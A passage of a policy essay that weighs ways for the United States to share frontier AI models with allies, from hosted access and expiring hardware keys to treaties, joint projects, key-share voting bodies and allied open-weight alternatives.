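| Joint development | The lead partner, or every partner | Whoever has a copy or the keys | Whoever runs each copy | Any partner with a copy |
| A shared body with votes | The body | The members, by vote | The body's staff | A disloyal employee, or a host country that seizes the site |

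The holder gives up the least by offering hosted access, because it needs no extra copy of the weights and the holder can end it in an evening. NATO already relies on this kind of service. UA.News' *OpenAI gives NATO AI models for cyber defense* reports that NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in allied networks and, by OpenAI's account, processes up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. The agency would have to move a great deal of work elsewhere if its supplier withdrew.

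An ally that uses a hosted model also exposes its secrets to the developer. NDTV Profit reports that two pilot projects in the British government used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If a government finds such flaws through a hosted model, the queries and answers on the developer's servers amount to a guide to attacking that government's systems. American courts can compel US companies to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. A developer can promise to delete the queries at once, but then it can't use them to detect misuse.

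#### Keeping the keys

Hosting a model on allied soil could keep the ally's queries secret. The developer would send weights that run only on approved chips to a data centre in an allied country, such as Australia, and keep the key. Australian staff could run the servers, so the queries would not have to leave the country. The developer would be unable to see misuse and would have to rely on the ally to look for it.

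The keys could expire, and their lifetime would determine how quickly the holder could end the arrangement. With a one-day key, the developer could stop the model within a day, but so could a broken cable or a dispute in Washington. A 30-day key would in effect give the ally a month's notice of any cut-off, which would have kept allied users connected through the two and a half weeks of the June 2026 directive. A notice period is probably the easiest concession for a holder to make, but it works only if the hardware lock does, and today's chips may not resist tampering by an intelligence service that has them in its own building.

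Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, for a second site to train its models, according to Head Topics. A training site can't work with only an encrypted finished model, because the weights change throughout the run and engineers need access to them. If the Australian government took over the site, it might find the newest weights unencrypted.

Allies worry that Washington could order an American company to stop serving them. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government told it to suspend its cloud services there, and that it would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if necessary. A similar deposit of model weights would reassure allies more than a promise of litigation, but it would also create another copy to guard and require exact rules on who may access it and when.

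#### Treaties and joint projects

Under a treaty, the holder would give the ally a usable copy of the weights in return for promises about security, use and onward transfer. The 1958 nuclear agreement between Britain and the United States shows that such an exchange can last for decades. But the ally could run its copy without permission, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The treaty would also need to cover models trained from the original or on its outputs. Otherwise, the ally could pass on a very similar model without breaching the treaty.

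The holder would keep some influence through updates. A copy of the weights falls behind newer models within months, so an ally that wanted the next version would have reason to keep its promises about the one it already had. The United States had similar influence over Britain, which depended on American supplies for its Polaris missiles. This influence is useful against a government that gradually becomes careless, but of little use against a spy or a government that has decided to break with the United States.

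Joint development spreads know-how as well as weights. In the 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were jointly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took home designs and lists of suppliers. These designs and contacts helped Pakistan build a bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The technology spread even though all three partners were reliable allies.

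The lead partner can reduce this risk by sharing less. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35 fighter, but Washington refused to give any of them the aircraft's full source code. Washington removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system. A partner in an AI project on those terms would help pay for a model it could not run alone, so its position would be close to that of a customer of a hosted service.

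#### Votes and key shares

Several researchers have proposed an international laboratory that would build and hold frontier models for its member states, often citing CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the example. Unlike CERN, which publishes its results, this laboratory would have to keep its models secret. The satellite organisation Intelsat, founded in 1964, is a closer precedent for how members would vote. Its members' votes depended on their investment, and the American company Comsat began with 61 percent of the votes.

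Intelsat's founders did not want Comsat, the US member, to decide everything. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. Comsat started with 61 percent, so the threshold was 73.5 percent. Neither Comsat nor the other members, who together held 39 percent, could reach that alone. The United States kept a veto but gave up the power to act alone, which may be the largest concession any leading country would make.

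Cryptography could enforce a vote of this kind over weights. A standard method divides the key that decrypts a file into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it. The members can therefore choose how hard it is to use the model and how easy it is to block:

members needed to block use = *n* − *k* + 1

If five members hold one share each and three shares are required, any three members can run the model and any three can block it by refusing. If all five shares are required, any one member has a veto. A low threshold (*k*) makes theft easier because a thief needs only *k* shares, while a high one means that losing a single share, or one member electing a hostile government, can make the model unusable. A country with a larger vote can hold more than one share.

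The shares do not control what happens after the members agree. Once the chips have decrypted the weights, somebody has to stop the staff from copying them and the host government from seizing the facility. Members also have to decide who may query the model between votes, so the body would need rules on use much like those in a licence. The United States would have to submit its best models, or the chips to build better ones, to the members' vote while it was still ahead. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would give up its position first. An AI body limited to allies would start with more trust, but the leading country would still give up the most.

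### Build, adopt or depend

An ally that rejects all of these terms can train its own models or adopt open-weight ones. Both options have gained support in Europe since June. EU leaders put "AI sovereignty" (the ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers) on the agenda of a summit in Dublin on 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) links European anxiety about dependence to the June cut-off. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

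European AI companies disagree about whether Europe should try to build its own frontier models. Digital Magazin's *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa* quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, who says that Europe would lose what remains of its place in the world if it gave up on frontier models. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI tools to lawyers, calls the attempt to build a competitive laboratory now "very wishful thinking" and would rather see Europe profit from using the technology. Each man's position favours his own company's business. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, leaned towards Junestrand's view in September when she said that Europe need not develop the technology to benefit most from it.

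Junestrand is probably right about the next year or two. Mistral trails both American and Chinese developers. But an ally that mainly fears a sudden cut-off only needs a model good enough to keep hospitals, ministries and software companies working. Given the measurements of how capability spreads, a model a few months behind the frontier might be enough, and training one would be much cheaper than developing a leading model.

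Adopting open weights is even cheaper. RUSI warns that excluding allies will push countries towards open weights. It notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. This is the worst result for Washington, which would have neither custody of the model nor influence over its supplier.

The evidence that American restrictions cause this shift is thin so far. Several of RUSI's examples began before the June directive, including Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced in February. Price, local languages and privacy give countries good reasons to use open models regardless of American policy. The cut-off may have hardened opinions more than it changed which software people use. Countries that obeyed a ban on open weights would lose the option of open models altogether. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight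 Lies* what that would mean for digital sovereignty.

The main argument against sharing is the risk of theft and onward transfer, which grows with the number of copies. If each allied site independently had a 3 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, ten sites would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one loss. Real sites would not be equally safe, and a capable thief would choose the weakest. Both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks began with copies held outside the developer.

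This argument is strong against sending usable weights to ten allies and weaker against sending encrypted copies. It hardly applies to hosted access, which ENISA and NATO were seeking, because hosting creates no new copy to steal. A hosted user can still misuse the model or collect its answers for distillation, but the developer can check an allied agency's identity more easily than an ordinary customer's. The June directive and the September request therefore withheld the form of sharing that endangers custody least.

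Using several American suppliers only partly reduces the risk for an allied government. The EU could turn to GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos because Commerce had restricted Anthropic and not OpenAI, but in September the White House made its request to both companies. An open-weight model on the ally's own chips would have kept running through both episodes, though it would have been some months behind.
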